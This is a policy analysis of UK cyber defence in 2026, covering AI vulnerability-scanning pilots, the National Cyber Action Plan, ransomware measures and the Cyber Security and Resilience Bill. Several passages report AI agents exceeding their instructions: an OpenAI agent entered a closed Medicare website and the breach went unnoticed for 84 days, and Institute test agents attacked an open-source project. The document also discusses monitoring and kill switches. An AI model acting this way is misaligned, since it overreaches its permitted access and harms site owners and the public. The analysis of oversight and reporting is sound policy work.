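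The press release also wrongly describes the old period of nearly two months as time in which a weakness "could go unnoticed". According to its notes, the period starts when the service alerts the owner. The figures therefore measure how long owners take to act on a warning, and a flaw may have existed for years before that.

Faster repairs greatly reduce the number of flaws open to attack. If a government finds ten flaws a day and takes an average of 50 days to repair each one, about 500 are open at any time. The general rule, Little's law, is that the number open equals the number found per day multiplied by the average days to repair.

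| Kind of flaw | Median repair time before | Median repair time after | Open at ten a day, before | Open at ten a day, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name system | 50 days | 8 days | 500 | 80 |
| Other | 53 days | 32 days | 530 | 320 |

The rule uses the average repair time, but the government published medians. A few flaws that stay open for a year would raise the average a lot and barely change the median, so the true numbers are probably higher. Still, under the rule, a fall in repair time from 50 days to eight should cut the backlog by 84% if the number of flaws found each day stays the same, which is close to the 75% fall in critical domain flaws that the government reported.

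The service resolves about 400 confirmed vulnerabilities a month. But The Record's *After years of government cyber trouble, UK turns to automated scanning* pointed out that officials did not disclose how often attackers had exploited the flaws, or whether the total number of flaws had changed. Without those figures, nobody outside government can tell how many breaches the faster repairs have prevented.

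### The extension of 12 October

Narayan's "urgent extension" put three ministers in charge of using frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems: himself, the security minister and the cyber minister at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. In his written statement, he gave priority to the "highest risk systems" and described the extension as a step towards a broader government capability to use AI in cyber defence.

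Repairing the riskiest systems first is sensible, but it will be harder than the hackathons were. Much of the code in those systems is presumably private, and some of it will be sensitive. Departments could send public code to an AI company almost at once, but before they send the code of a tax or border system, they will have to decide which company may see it and where the model will run. A mistaken repair to such a system could also do more damage than one to a small website.

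The UK government's guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, accepts that AI shortens the time departments have between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. It still allows them to keep code closed only where publishing it would create a specific, credible route to harm. Closing all government code would also do little about code that attackers had already copied.

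### The £130 million

On 24 October, ahead of the Budget, the Treasury announced £130 million for AI cyber defence. This was part of a package of more than £600 million for AI, which also gave the Institute a further £120 million. Stan reports that £60 million of the cyber defence money was for the National Cyber Shield programme and £70 million for a new National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre.

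Dan Jarvis, the security minister, had already outlined the Cyber Shield in April, and Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, described a programme to protect energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. In July the NCSC invited AI companies, universities and infrastructure operators to help build the shield. Its "red" agents would look for weaknesses as an attacker does, and its "blue" agents would defend. Asokan (2026), in *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate*, adds that the shield is meant to find flaws in old systems and coordinate repairs nationally.

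According to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*, the NCSC plans to start by finding flaws at machine speed and move on later to automated repair. That is the right order, because a false alarm from a scanner wastes an engineer's time, while an agent that acts on one could take down a working hospital system. Agents with permission to change live systems would also need tight limits, given how often agents exceeded their instructions over the summer. Stan notes that the Treasury did not say when the tools would come into use or how far they would act without human oversight.

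A challenge fund for British AI and cyber security companies makes up £25 million of the £60 million. The government also plans to look into a regulatory sandbox where companies could try out agents for security work under supervision.

The NERV Centre will use AI to look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, beyond the government's own code. This is a much larger task than the pilots, and the government will have less control over repairs. It can tell one of its own departments to fix a flaw, but a power company or a manufacturer has to find the money and staff itself. The centre could end up with a detailed list of the country's vulnerabilities, which it would have to keep very secure, and little influence over how quickly anyone fixes them.

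### Old systems and scarce staff

Galbraith (2026) argues in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* that the success of both programmes depends on execution as well as technology. The pilots support this argument. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre wrote that "finding isn't the same as fixing", because every confirmed flaw still had to join the ordinary repair queue.

Little's law applies only when repairs keep up with discoveries. Suppose AI raises the number of real flaws found from 10 a day to 30, and the staff can repair 15. The backlog then grows by 15 a day, or about 450 a month, while the scanning continues. Finding these flaws does not make the systems weaker, because they were already there. But once the backlog is growing, more scanning makes the systems safer only if it helps the staff repair the most dangerous flaws first.

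Old systems are harder to repair. When a supplier has stopped issuing updates, or the people who understood the code have retired, a department may have to isolate or replace the system, and replacement can take years. In January 2026 the government acknowledged that its reliance on such technology was the underlying problem. According to The Record, it also admitted that it could no longer realistically meet its target of protecting all government organisations against known threats by 2030. A year earlier, the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, had found that skills gaps were the biggest risk to the government's cyber resilience.

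The government launched a dedicated Cyber Profession in February to address staffing, with more competitive pay and benefits, a central recruitment hub, an academy and apprenticeships. The profession is part of a £210 million plan for the public sector's own systems, separate from the National Cyber Action Plan that Narayan promised in October. The October package added a centre in Manchester to train government cyber and AI specialists.

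These measures are reasonable but slow. The first phase of the UK's *Government Cyber Action Plan*, "building", runs until March 2027, and the next, "scaling", until 2029. The Institute estimates that open-weight models will match the cyber skills of today's closed models in four to seven months. An apprentice who starts now will probably still be in training when attackers can freely download models close to those used in the pilots.

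Using AI for the repairs as well would be faster. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre says that AI "shows promise" here, but that departments must fit AI-written patches into processes designed around people without overwhelming them. Even a good patch needs someone to review it and a system that can accept it. The government needs money to replace old systems that no longer accept patches, and neither of the two programmes in the £130 million is for that.

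## The National Cyber Action Plan

The National Cyber Action Plan is meant to help defend the wider economy against criminals and hostile states. Departments can use frontier AI to repair their own code, but many of the organisations whose failure would hurt the country most are private companies. The plan is separate from the Government Cyber Action Plan, which covers only the public sector's own systems. Narayan promised the new plan in his written statement to Parliament on 12 October, but the government had not published it by 5 December 2026.

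The attack on Jaguar Land Rover in September 2025 shows why a private company's security is a public concern. The carmaker could not build vehicles for more than a month. According to The Record's *Launch of UK's National Cyber Action Plan delayed amid Labour leadership crisis*, the non-profit Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations in the supply chain. The company put its own loss at £680 million. The two figures come from different sources, but if both are roughly right, nearly two-thirds of the cost fell on others. A company that bases its security budget only on its own potential losses will therefore spend too little from the country's point of view. The government underwrote a £1.5 billion loan to help the carmaker support its suppliers.

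### A year of delays

The plan began as an update to the National Cyber Strategy of 2022. Pat McFadden, then a senior Cabinet Office minister, first promised it for 2025. It was still unpublished in November 2026, when attackers targeted the Department for Work and Pensions, which McFadden was running.

| When | Who gave the date | Expected publication |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Pat McFadden | Before the end of 2025 |
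| April 2026 | Dan Jarvis, the security minister | "This summer" |
| Early July 2026 | Unnamed sources | 6 July |
| Early November 2026 | Unnamed sources | Mid-November |
| 26 November 2026 | Unnamed sources | 9 December |
| 3 December 2026 | The Cabinet Office | "Next week" |

The government dropped the July date because Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister and it did not want to launch the plan during a leadership contest. Nobody has explained the November delay. *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reports that a government spokesperson declined to discuss the timing and said only that ministers remained committed to publishing the plan. The latest date is firmer than the earlier ones because the Cabinet Office named the week in a press release, although the same release also says "later this month".

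The name had changed by January 2026, when Jarvis told the Commons about a "new national cyber action plan", according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber-crime* (2026). An action plan should be more specific than a strategy, setting out who will do what and by when. Martin's sources said the critical details would be in the implementation schedule.

The delay may have improved the plan, because a text ready for 6 July would not have covered the Medicare breach or the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks. But companies have spent most of a year without the guidance ministers promised them, and nobody outside government knows how much of the July text has changed.

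### What the plan will contain

Jarvis leads the work from the Cabinet Office, and the plan is due to include his call to action to businesses. Narayan made a similar call, saying that cyber security "must be a matter for every boardroom in Britain".

The government confirmed the first measures on 3 December, and they concern ransomware, malicious software that criminals use to lock or steal data until the victim pays. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) lists three:

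- a ban on ransom payments by public bodies, such as schools, councils and hospitals, and by operators of critical infrastructure;
- a duty on medium and large businesses to report ransomware attacks;
- £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses use the NCSC's services and respond to attacks.

The money is probably not new. In his CYBERUK speech in April, Jarvis announced £90 million for cyber resilience, including help for small and medium-sized businesses.

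The reporting duty is weaker than officials once wanted. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, explains that earlier proposals would have made every victim report an attack and obtain a licence before paying. Under the new version, medium and large organisations must report within 72 hours of discovering an attack and again after 28 days. They can pay first and tell the government afterwards, so officials lose the chance to stop a payment that would break sanctions. Still, the duty should give the government much better information than it has now. Just over 300 businesses reported ransomware voluntarily in the past year, and Jarvis admitted that the government lacks a full picture.

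The payment ban rests on the idea that criminals will leave a victim alone if they know it cannot pay. Criminals can easily recognise a school or a hospital, but for security reasons the government will not publish a full list of critical infrastructure operators. A spokesperson did not answer when Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who cannot tell whether a victim is covered.

Experts have also doubted that banning some victims from paying ransoms would change whom criminals attack, because ransomware gangs are largely opportunistic. If the ban covered a tenth of a gang's victims, and those victims would otherwise have paid as often and as much as the rest, the gang's income would fall by a tenth. That is little reason to stop, and AI tools that make each attempt cheaper could easily make up the difference. Victims covered by the ban would also lose the option of paying to recover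 their systems. An official told Parliament that ransomware attacks on councils had incapacitated social care systems and cut staff off from information they needed to protect vulnerable people. Under the ban, a council in that position would have to rebuild its systems, however long that took. The ban may still be right, since paying doesn't guarantee recovery and helps fund the next attack, but its benefits are less certain than the Cabinet Office suggests in its headline.

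These measures also have little to do with the dangers Narayan described in October. The ransomware proposals date from 2024, long before AI agents were breaking into real systems. A ban on payments would do nothing about an agent that enters a website by accident, and little about a hostile state that wants secrets or disruption more than money. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says hostile states are behind most attacks on British infrastructure.

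The rest of the plan may deal with these threats more directly. According to The Record, it will have three pillars: Threat, Growth and Resilience. The Record also reports that people familiar with the plan expect it to reflect a lecture Horne gave in June. Horne divided cyberspace into a "near space", where individual organisations defend themselves, a "far space", where the state acts against its adversaries, and a "mid space" of shared cloud, technology and telecommunications systems. Most of the mid space is privately owned, and he said the government would work with the providers to make it harder to attack.

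Having telecoms companies block malicious websites could matter more than any appeal to company boards, because each block protects all of a provider's customers at once, including small firms that have never heard of the plan. It would also require the cooperation of a few large providers instead of hundreds of thousands of businesses.

### What a plan can and cannot require

The government needs a law to make the plan's ransomware measures binding. Without one, ministers can spend money, direct their own departments and tell companies what they expect, but they cannot forbid a private company to pay a ransom or penalise one that fails to report an attack. The government intends to use the National Security Bill, which Martin expects it to introduce in 2027. Until Parliament passes the bill, a power company can still pay ransoms unless the payment would breach sanctions or another existing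 law.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will place separate legal duties on operators of essential services, but following the call to action will be voluntary for most other businesses.

The October Budget may lead to a tougher measure. In it, the government promised to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Customers now bear much of the cost of damage caused by software flaws. If software makers had to pay for that damage, they would have a financial reason to fix flaws before selling their products. But a consultation is an early step, and later steps can take a long time, as they have for the ransomware proposals.

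### The Cyber Resilience Pledge

Companies do not have to wait for the plan to find out what the government wants from them. It launched the Cyber Resilience Pledge on 7 July 2026, the day after the plan was due, and describes it as a central pillar of the plan. A company that signs makes three commitments:

- to make cyber security a responsibility of its board;
- to join Early Warning, a free NCSC service that alerts organisations to signs of an attack on them;
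- to take a "risk-based approach" to requiring its suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate.

The *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge Pack* also asks signatories to publish the pledge on their websites within two months and to report their progress every year. Customers and investors can therefore notice if a company stops reporting, but breaking the pledge carries no penalty.

The third commitment is less strict than official summaries suggest. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) shortens it to "Require Cyber Essentials across supply chains". In Mott MacDonald's *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge*, the text that the engineering consultancy signed lets the board exempt suppliers if this fits the company's risk appetite and the company gets adequate assurance another way. Some flexibility is sensible, since a caterer with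 no access to a company's network poses less risk than its payroll provider. But it also allows companies to keep the pledge while setting very different requirements for their suppliers.

Few large companies signed the pledge at first. Ministers had written to the chair and chief executive of every company in the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London stock market. Eight months later, fewer than 15 of them were among the 70 founding signatories, according to The Record's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms*. Another 20 of the 70 were strategic suppliers to the government, which may have felt obliged to sign. By mid-September the pledge had more than 140 signatories.

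Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, thought the number of signatories was low, but he would be surprised if most FTSE 350 companies did not already meet an equivalent standard. If he is right, the number of signatories is a poor measure of how well those companies protect themselves. It matters more for their suppliers, because large customers can require security measures that ministers can only recommend. If 100 large companies each required certificates from 100 different uncertified suppliers, the scheme would gain 10,000 certificates.

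MacColl also said that in British cyber policy, a voluntary pledge often comes shortly before regulation. Too few signatures would give ministers a reason to legislate.

### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for organisations that have basic protections against common attacks. They must use firewalls, set up their devices securely, install updates, limit who can access what, and protect against malicious software. At the standard level, an organisation answers a questionnaire about these protections and an assessor reviews the answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests its systems.

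The scheme began in June 2014, and the government soon required the certificate for some of its contracts. By 2019 it was issuing over 15,000 certificates a year, according to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* brochure. In the year to 30 June 2026 it issued 61,430, of which 46,245 were standard and 15,185 were Plus. The annual total had risen by 2,340 in three months, so the 10,000 extra certificates in the example above would exceed a year's growth at that pace.

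A certificate lasts 12 months, so the annual total is close to the number in force. The number of certified organisations is probably lower, because those with Plus must first get the standard certificate and so may appear in the total twice. Britain has more than a million businesses with employees, so after 12 years the scheme has reached only a few per cent of them.

The government's main evidence that the certificate works comes from insurers. Narayan (2025) told Parliament that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance than uncertified ones. Some of that difference must come from the kind of organisation that seeks a certificate, since a careful company would probably have fewer breaches anyway. Narayan also said the government had no data on whether certified organisations had reported an incident in the past year, so it could not check the insurers'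 figure against actual attacks.

Even if the true effect is half as large, these fairly simple precautions would be well worth taking. The effect also fits the NCSC's finding that good practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw in the autumn. In April Jarvis said that basic cyber hygiene was "no longer optional", but it is still not mandatory for most British companies.

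### The charge of complacency

On 16 November 2026, the cross-party House of Lords National Resilience Committee accused the government of not taking such dangers seriously enough. *Are we ready?* says the government "appears complacent and the UK is underprepared" in the face of "potentially catastrophic risks".

The committee's criticism covered power cuts, interruptions to the water supply, biochemical hazards and damage to undersea cables, as well as the cyber attacks that headlines about the report focused on. Its main complaint was that existing plans cover one emergency at a time, when several could happen together or set each other off. It found dozens of committees, strategies and action plans with "resilience" in their titles, most of them unconnected to the others, and the National Cyber Action Plan could easily become another unconnected plan.

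The committee cited more than 90,000 attempted cyber attacks a year on Britain's defence system, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious or succeeded. Testimony from Michael Brunton-Spall, a senior official in the Government Cyber Unit, is stronger evidence. He described the public sector's resilience as "extremely low", and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness of systems that his own unit helps to protect. Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, answered "no" when asked whether the government's plans were adequate to the severity of the threat.

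This testimony supports "underprepared" better than "complacent", because a government whose own official describes the problem so bluntly to Parliament is at least aware of it. Ministers' delay in acting is better evidence of complacency. Baroness Northover, a Liberal Democrat member of the committee, told Martin that the continued absence of the plan was "not just frustrating, it is serious".

The Cabinet Office thanked the committee and promised to review its report carefully. It agreed that government and society needed to act together to improve resilience, and added, "That is exactly what this government is doing." Its statement did not address the charge of complacency. Officials have argued elsewhere that substantial work has gone on despite the delays. The October Budget put new money into AI cyber defence and the Institute, but most of it pays for the government's own capabilities,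 and the committee also asked for more from business.

In its summary, *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), the committee called for a cabinet minister responsible solely for resilience, regular stress tests across sectors, and legal duties for businesses essential to the country's resilience. It thought the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would provide a useful baseline but was too limited in scope.

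## Incident response and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The National Cyber Action Plan mostly covers preparing for attacks. On 12 October Narayan promised plans for what the government should do while an AI agent is causing serious harm, and said he was considering what the law should require organisations to report about such incidents. The government is still writing the response plans. Any reporting duty would come through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, seven months before OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare website.

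### How an incident with agents differs

The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident with AI agents could unfold "quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. The evidence from 2026 is stronger for the wider reach than for the greater speed.

In the Institute's July tests, a single attack on an open-source project involved its maintainer, GitHub and a student in Texas, and each could see only part of what the agent was doing. Many organisations use the same few models. If 40 hospitals run agents built on one model, a fault in it could affect all 40 on the same day, whereas a criminal gang usually has to attack its targets one by one.

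Agents can act fast. GPT-6.2 Astra once completed the Zero Energy range in just over five hours. In the known accidents, though, most of the time passed before the people affected knew anything was wrong. The Institute stopped its agents within an hour of the alert, but that was up to three days after they had started. Services Australia heard about the Medicare breach after 84 days. A response plan that begins when somebody raises the alarm would have missed the longest part of both incidents.

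Investigators may also struggle to reconstruct what happened. According to guidance summarised in Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), agents' failures are harder to trace because agents act quickly and can reach into outside systems.

It can also be unclear who is responsible, because one company may build the model, a second may turn it into an agent, and a third may give it the task that goes wrong on a fourth organisation's computers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) explains that those who provide or deploy agents face overlapping British and EU rules, depending on what the agent does, where it operates and who uses it. The Medicare case was simpler than most will be, because OpenAI both built the model and ran the agent.

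Finally, the victim may be unable to stop the agent. A hospital can disconnect its own machines, but if the model runs on servers in the United States, only the developer or its hosting company can shut it down. With an open-weight model, even the developer can't do that.

### The response plans

In his written statement of 12 October, Narayan said the government must be able to establish quickly what has gone wrong in such an incident, contain the risks and support those affected. The Cabinet Office is working on this with the NCSC, the Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, whose cyber minister is Liz Lloyd.

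He did not say which body would do what. The NCSC already helps victims of serious cyber attacks, and the Institute has staff who can work out from an agent's records why it acted as it did. Neither can order a foreign company to stop a model. The plan therefore needs someone at each large developer with the authority to shut down an agent at any hour, and an agreement on how quickly the developer will hand over its records. It also needs to specify who in government takes charge, since an agent that moves from a hospital's network to a bank's would involve at least two regulators.

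Narayan called this work "first steps" and promised to build on it "in the weeks and months ahead". Since then the government does not seem to have published a plan, a timetable or the name of a lead body. It may be justified in keeping some operational details secret, but companies that run essential services need to know whom to contact.

### Whom the Bill covers

The Bill updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which set security duties for organisations the country relies on. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords that those regulations cover operators in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, as well as some digital services. The digital services are online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing.

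Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)* (2026) lists the additions:

- data centres above a certain size;
- large load controllers, companies that remotely manage a lot of electricity use, for example by car chargers;
- managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT systems;
- critical suppliers, which regulators can designate one by one.

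The last of these matters most for AI. In committee, Narayan called size an imperfect proxy for risk and said the critical supplier provisions could bring in smaller companies too (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026). The law firm Travers Smith says in *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* that the newly covered organisations are in scope if they provide the relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established.

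The Bill excludes central government, as well as digital and managed service providers under "public authority oversight", meaning that public authorities control them or appoint most of their board. Narayan justified the exclusions in Hansard (2026) by saying that the government's own cyber security strategy already binds these bodies. That strategy is a weaker guarantee than a law with fines, particularly as the government has admitted that it will probably miss its own 2030 target.

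AI developers are not on the list either. Howse (2026) reported in *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* that peers complained on 14 July of an "AI-shaped hole" in the Bill. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones then proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of a digital service. According to the explanatory note UK Parliament published with the amendment, its purpose was to find out whether the definition already includes generative AI models and agents. That is a fair question, because a company that sells access to a model over the internet looks much like a cloud computing provider. If two peers who specialise in technology could not tell from the text, a developer's lawyers could argue it either way.

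### Reports, regulators and fines

An organisation covered by the Bill would have to send an initial report within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller one within 72 hours. MLex's *UK businesses to face new cybersecurity duties, increased oversight in bill* (2025) reported both deadlines when the government announced the Bill. Both reports would go to the organisation's regulator and to the NCSC. Data centres and digital and managed service providers would also have to notify customers likely to be harmed by the incident.

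Several regulators divide the work. Ofcom, the communications regulator, covers data centres, the information commissioner covers digital and managed services, and other bodies cover sectors such as energy and water. This makes sense for ordinary failures, since a water inspector knows how a treatment plant operates. It suits AI agents less well, because the same model could cause trouble in five sectors and each of the five regulators would receive only one report.

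The 2018 regulations allow fines of up to £17 million. As introduced, the Bill raised the maximum for more serious breaches to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and set it at £10 million or 2% for lesser ones. A company with a turnover of £1 billion could face a fine of £40 million. Fines of this size should make boards take reporting seriously, but only if regulators can tell when an organisation has failed to report. In his Imperial speech, Narayan recalled that Parliament's early factory laws "achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them". The Bill could also achieve little, because few regulators have staff who understand AI agents.

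Some of the Bill's duties will also arrive late, because the UK government has left the rules on managing supplier risks to secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an Act. The rules could require contract terms, security checks or plans for continuing to operate if a supplier fails, all of which would help an organisation whose supplier's AI agent went wrong.

### Near misses

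Under the bill's current text, an event can count as an incident if it is "capable of having" a harmful effect, so some near misses may already be covered. One example is an intruder who could have damaged a power company's control system but left without touching anything. An amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) would narrow the definition to events "likely to have" such an effect. This would spare companies a lot of paperwork but exclude many of the near misses that Narayan said in October he wanted to hear about.

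In February Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow minister, had already made a proposal that covered near misses with AI. Under it, organisations deciding how significant an incident is would consider whether it involved a type of AI failure "not previously observed" in their sector. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) shows that his wording included failures whose effects had been reduced or prevented. Narayan was the minister responsible for the Bill at the time, and eight months later he was still considering how to get near misses reported. Spencer's version is narrower than a general duty to report near misses and in some ways better, because other organisations most need to know about new kinds of failure.

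A broad duty could easily produce more reports than anyone can read. If each of the 90,000 or more attempted attacks a year on Britain's defence system were a reportable near miss, defence alone would send about 250 reports a day. The definition of a near miss therefore has to distinguish an agent that somebody stopped at the last moment from one that was denied access and gave up.

Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the success of mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covers and how it defines "frontier" and "incident". She is right, but a definition of "frontier" may be unnecessary. A cheap open-weight model that gets into a hospital's records can do as much damage as an expensive one, so a rule based on what happened would work better than one based on the model.

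Developers are also better placed than targeted companies to spot near misses. If an agent tries to get into 50 companies and fails every time, each company sees one strange visitor among thousands and probably has nothing worth reporting, while the developer's records show all 50 attempts. Unless the reporting duty covers developers, regulators will miss many of the most informative cases.

### The other two changes

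Narayan also wants to reduce "AI-driven risk across organisations", the vaguest of the three changes. It could mean limits on what agents may do inside essential services, or checks on how many of those services depend on the same model. The government has not said which, and the two would require quite different rules.

The third change, proper review of serious AI incidents, could follow the example of air accident investigators, who look for causes and publish what they find so that other airlines can avoid the same mistake. A reviewer of an AI incident would need the agent's full records and probably some information about how the developer trained the model. The Institute's researchers could not fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour in July, partly because they lacked that information.

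The government acted on this a week after the speech. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October it tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. The government also committed to sharing information abroad only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance.

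Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gives a much more alarming account of the new clause. She writes that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make developers test their models, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. She argues that if an energy company used an AI model, the Bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier.

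The two accounts are compatible, because Smith, a critic of the clause, describes the furthest it could go, while the government describes its intended purpose. To find out why an agent misbehaved, a government must be able to demand evidence from the company that built it, and such a power will look broad until secondary legislation limits it. But courts and companies will have to work from the text, so Smith's reading is the safer guide to what a later minister could do with the clause.

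The new clause also weakens the objection that developers fall outside the Bill. The Bill may now cover them, but only if ministers make the necessary regulations. Enforcement would be difficult against a foreign company with no British office, and an open-weight developer may not even know that a British power company is using its model.

### Progress through Parliament

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
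| 12 November 2025 | Introduced in the Commons |
| 6 January 2026 | Second reading, Commons |
| February 2026 | Committee, Commons |
| 16 June 2026 | Report stage and third reading, Commons |
| 14 July 2026 | Second reading, Lords |
| 1 and 3 September 2026 | Committee, Lords |
| 26 October 2026 | Report stage due, Lords |

The dates up to September come from UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and the last date comes from Smith. After report stage, the Lords hold a third reading, and the Commons must then agree to any changes before the Bill can become law. The Lords National Resilience Committee still called it a bill in mid-November.

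The government therefore introduced its main AI provision one week before the last stage at which peers could easily rewrite it, and four months after MPs had finished their detailed work. Smith thought the debate on 26 October would be the only real chance for either House to examine the clause. MPs also consider Lords amendments, but usually in a short debate. In the government's defence, the Medicare breach only became public on 24 September. But Spencer had raised AI failures in February and peers had complained about the gap in July, so the government had less excuse for being unprepared.

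Peers had proposed going further. UK Parliament's list of amendments refers to a new clause from Lord Clement-Jones that would give the Institute powers of inspection and enforcement, and to another on an "Office for Cyber Resilience". A single office could at least combine reports that would otherwise go to separate regulators.

### A British Medicare case

Suppose an AI company's agent, while researching the cost of prescriptions in England, gets into a closed part of a government agency's public statistics website and reads some internal files. No patient records are involved. The company tells the agency 84 days later.

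The table shows who would have to report this under the Bill as it stood before the October amendment, and what Narayan's changes might add.

| Organisation | Duty under that text | What the changes might add |
|---|---|---|
| The government agency | Probably none, since central government is outside the Bill | Nothing, unless ministers extend it to government |
| A private company that runs the website | A report within 24 hours if the breach of its systems was significant | Reports of attempts that failed |
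| The AI company | Probably none | A duty to provide evidence for a review, and perhaps to report |

Quite possibly, then, nobody would have a legal duty to report the incident. Even the private company might decide that a few internal files on a statistics website were not significant. Data protection law would generally require a report to the information commissioner within 72 hours if the agent had read personal data, but in this example it did not. The agency would no doubt still tell the NCSC under the government's own rules.

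The Bill would apply to a more serious version of this incident. If the agent had got into an NHS trust's appointment system and the trust had to cancel operations, the trust would have to report the incident. If a managed service provider ran the system, both organisations might have to report it. This would be extra work, but it would help the authorities because each organisation would know things the other did not.

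The time limits would still do little to reduce the delay, because they start only when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. If they had applied in the Australian case, the owner would have learned of the breach on 10 September, sent its first report by 11 September and sent its fuller one by 13 September. It would have met both deadlines, but the regulator would still have heard about the breach 85 days after it happened.

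Baker made a similar point about Medicare. She told Muncaster that mandatory reporting must come with monitoring of agents as they run, so that somebody catches an incident when it happens "and not weeks later". Her company sells security software and stands to gain from such a rule, but the Institute's lack of this monitoring in July supports her argument.

Requiring the developer to report within 24 hours of becoming aware would help more if the developer had known for some time. Such a rule could have saved nearly all of the 84 days if OpenAI knew in June, but only better monitoring would have helped if it found out in September.

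### Demands for an off switch

Some MPs wanted a power to stop a dangerous system immediately. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed a new clause in the Commons, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, to create one. The clause would apply in an "AI security or operational emergency", in which the minister has reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system used by a data centre has caused or contributed to a security or operational compromise. Computer Weekly reported that the government could then shut down data centres and computer systems, and that the campaign group Control AI backed the proposal.

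By 11 September the government had rejected the idea of a kill switch. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same model remained available elsewhere, according to the BBC report carried by Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the best-known people warning about AI, sympathised with the decision. Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports his view that one country could not make such a switch work without the providers and the rest of the infrastructure.

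This is a good argument against relying on a British shutdown power to deal with a model in California. A Medicare-style agent would most likely be running on its developer's servers abroad, and closing a data centre in Slough would not stop it. The argument is weaker against having any shutdown power at all. If an agent in a British data centre were attacking British hospitals, a minister would want to be able to stop it there, whatever was happening in other countries. But closing the data centre would also interrupt unrelated services, which could include those used by other hospitals.

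The day after Narayan's speech, Muncaster quoted Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells access-control software, as saying that the government should consider kill switches in the Bill. "Everyone wants a 'big red button' to turn off rogue AI agents," he said. For most organisations, the practical version is being able to cancel an agent's passwords and access keys. They can set this up without waiting for Parliament, and cancelling the credentials stops the agent from using their systems wherever the model is running, unless the agent has already found another way in.

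As introduced, the Bill would let ministers direct regulated organisations as well as regulators when national security is at risk. This could include telling a power company to isolate a system. Ministers could order a British operator to cut its connection to a model abroad, but could not use the Bill to switch off the model itself.

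## Voluntary practice or legal powers over developers

The October amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might let ministers demand evidence from some AI developers after an incident. The government has not proposed a general duty to submit new models for testing or a power to stop their release. Narayan promised at Imperial College to legislate where necessary, but he argued mostly for expert institutions, using the cotton mills as his example.

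### The factory inspectors of 1833

Before 1833, Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but these achieved little because the state could not enforce them. That year Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan called this a modest beginning that established an important principle. He said that when technology changes "the balance of power in society", the government has to protect the people who are harmed, and that this takes institutions with deep expertise as well as laws.

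His argument about power would be a reason for public control even if every model were safe. A few companies, most of them American, decide how capable their models become and who may use them, and nobody in Britain elects them. Burnham made the democratic case more directly at the end of November, saying in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". This argument supports new legal powers better than it supports the present arrangement, because an institute that tests a model only when the company agrees takes no power away from the company.

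The national security argument suits the Institute better. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute argued that state testers are unusually well placed to judge security risks because of the information available to them. A company can find out that its model helps with a step in making a weapon, but a government is more likely to know who is seeking that help.

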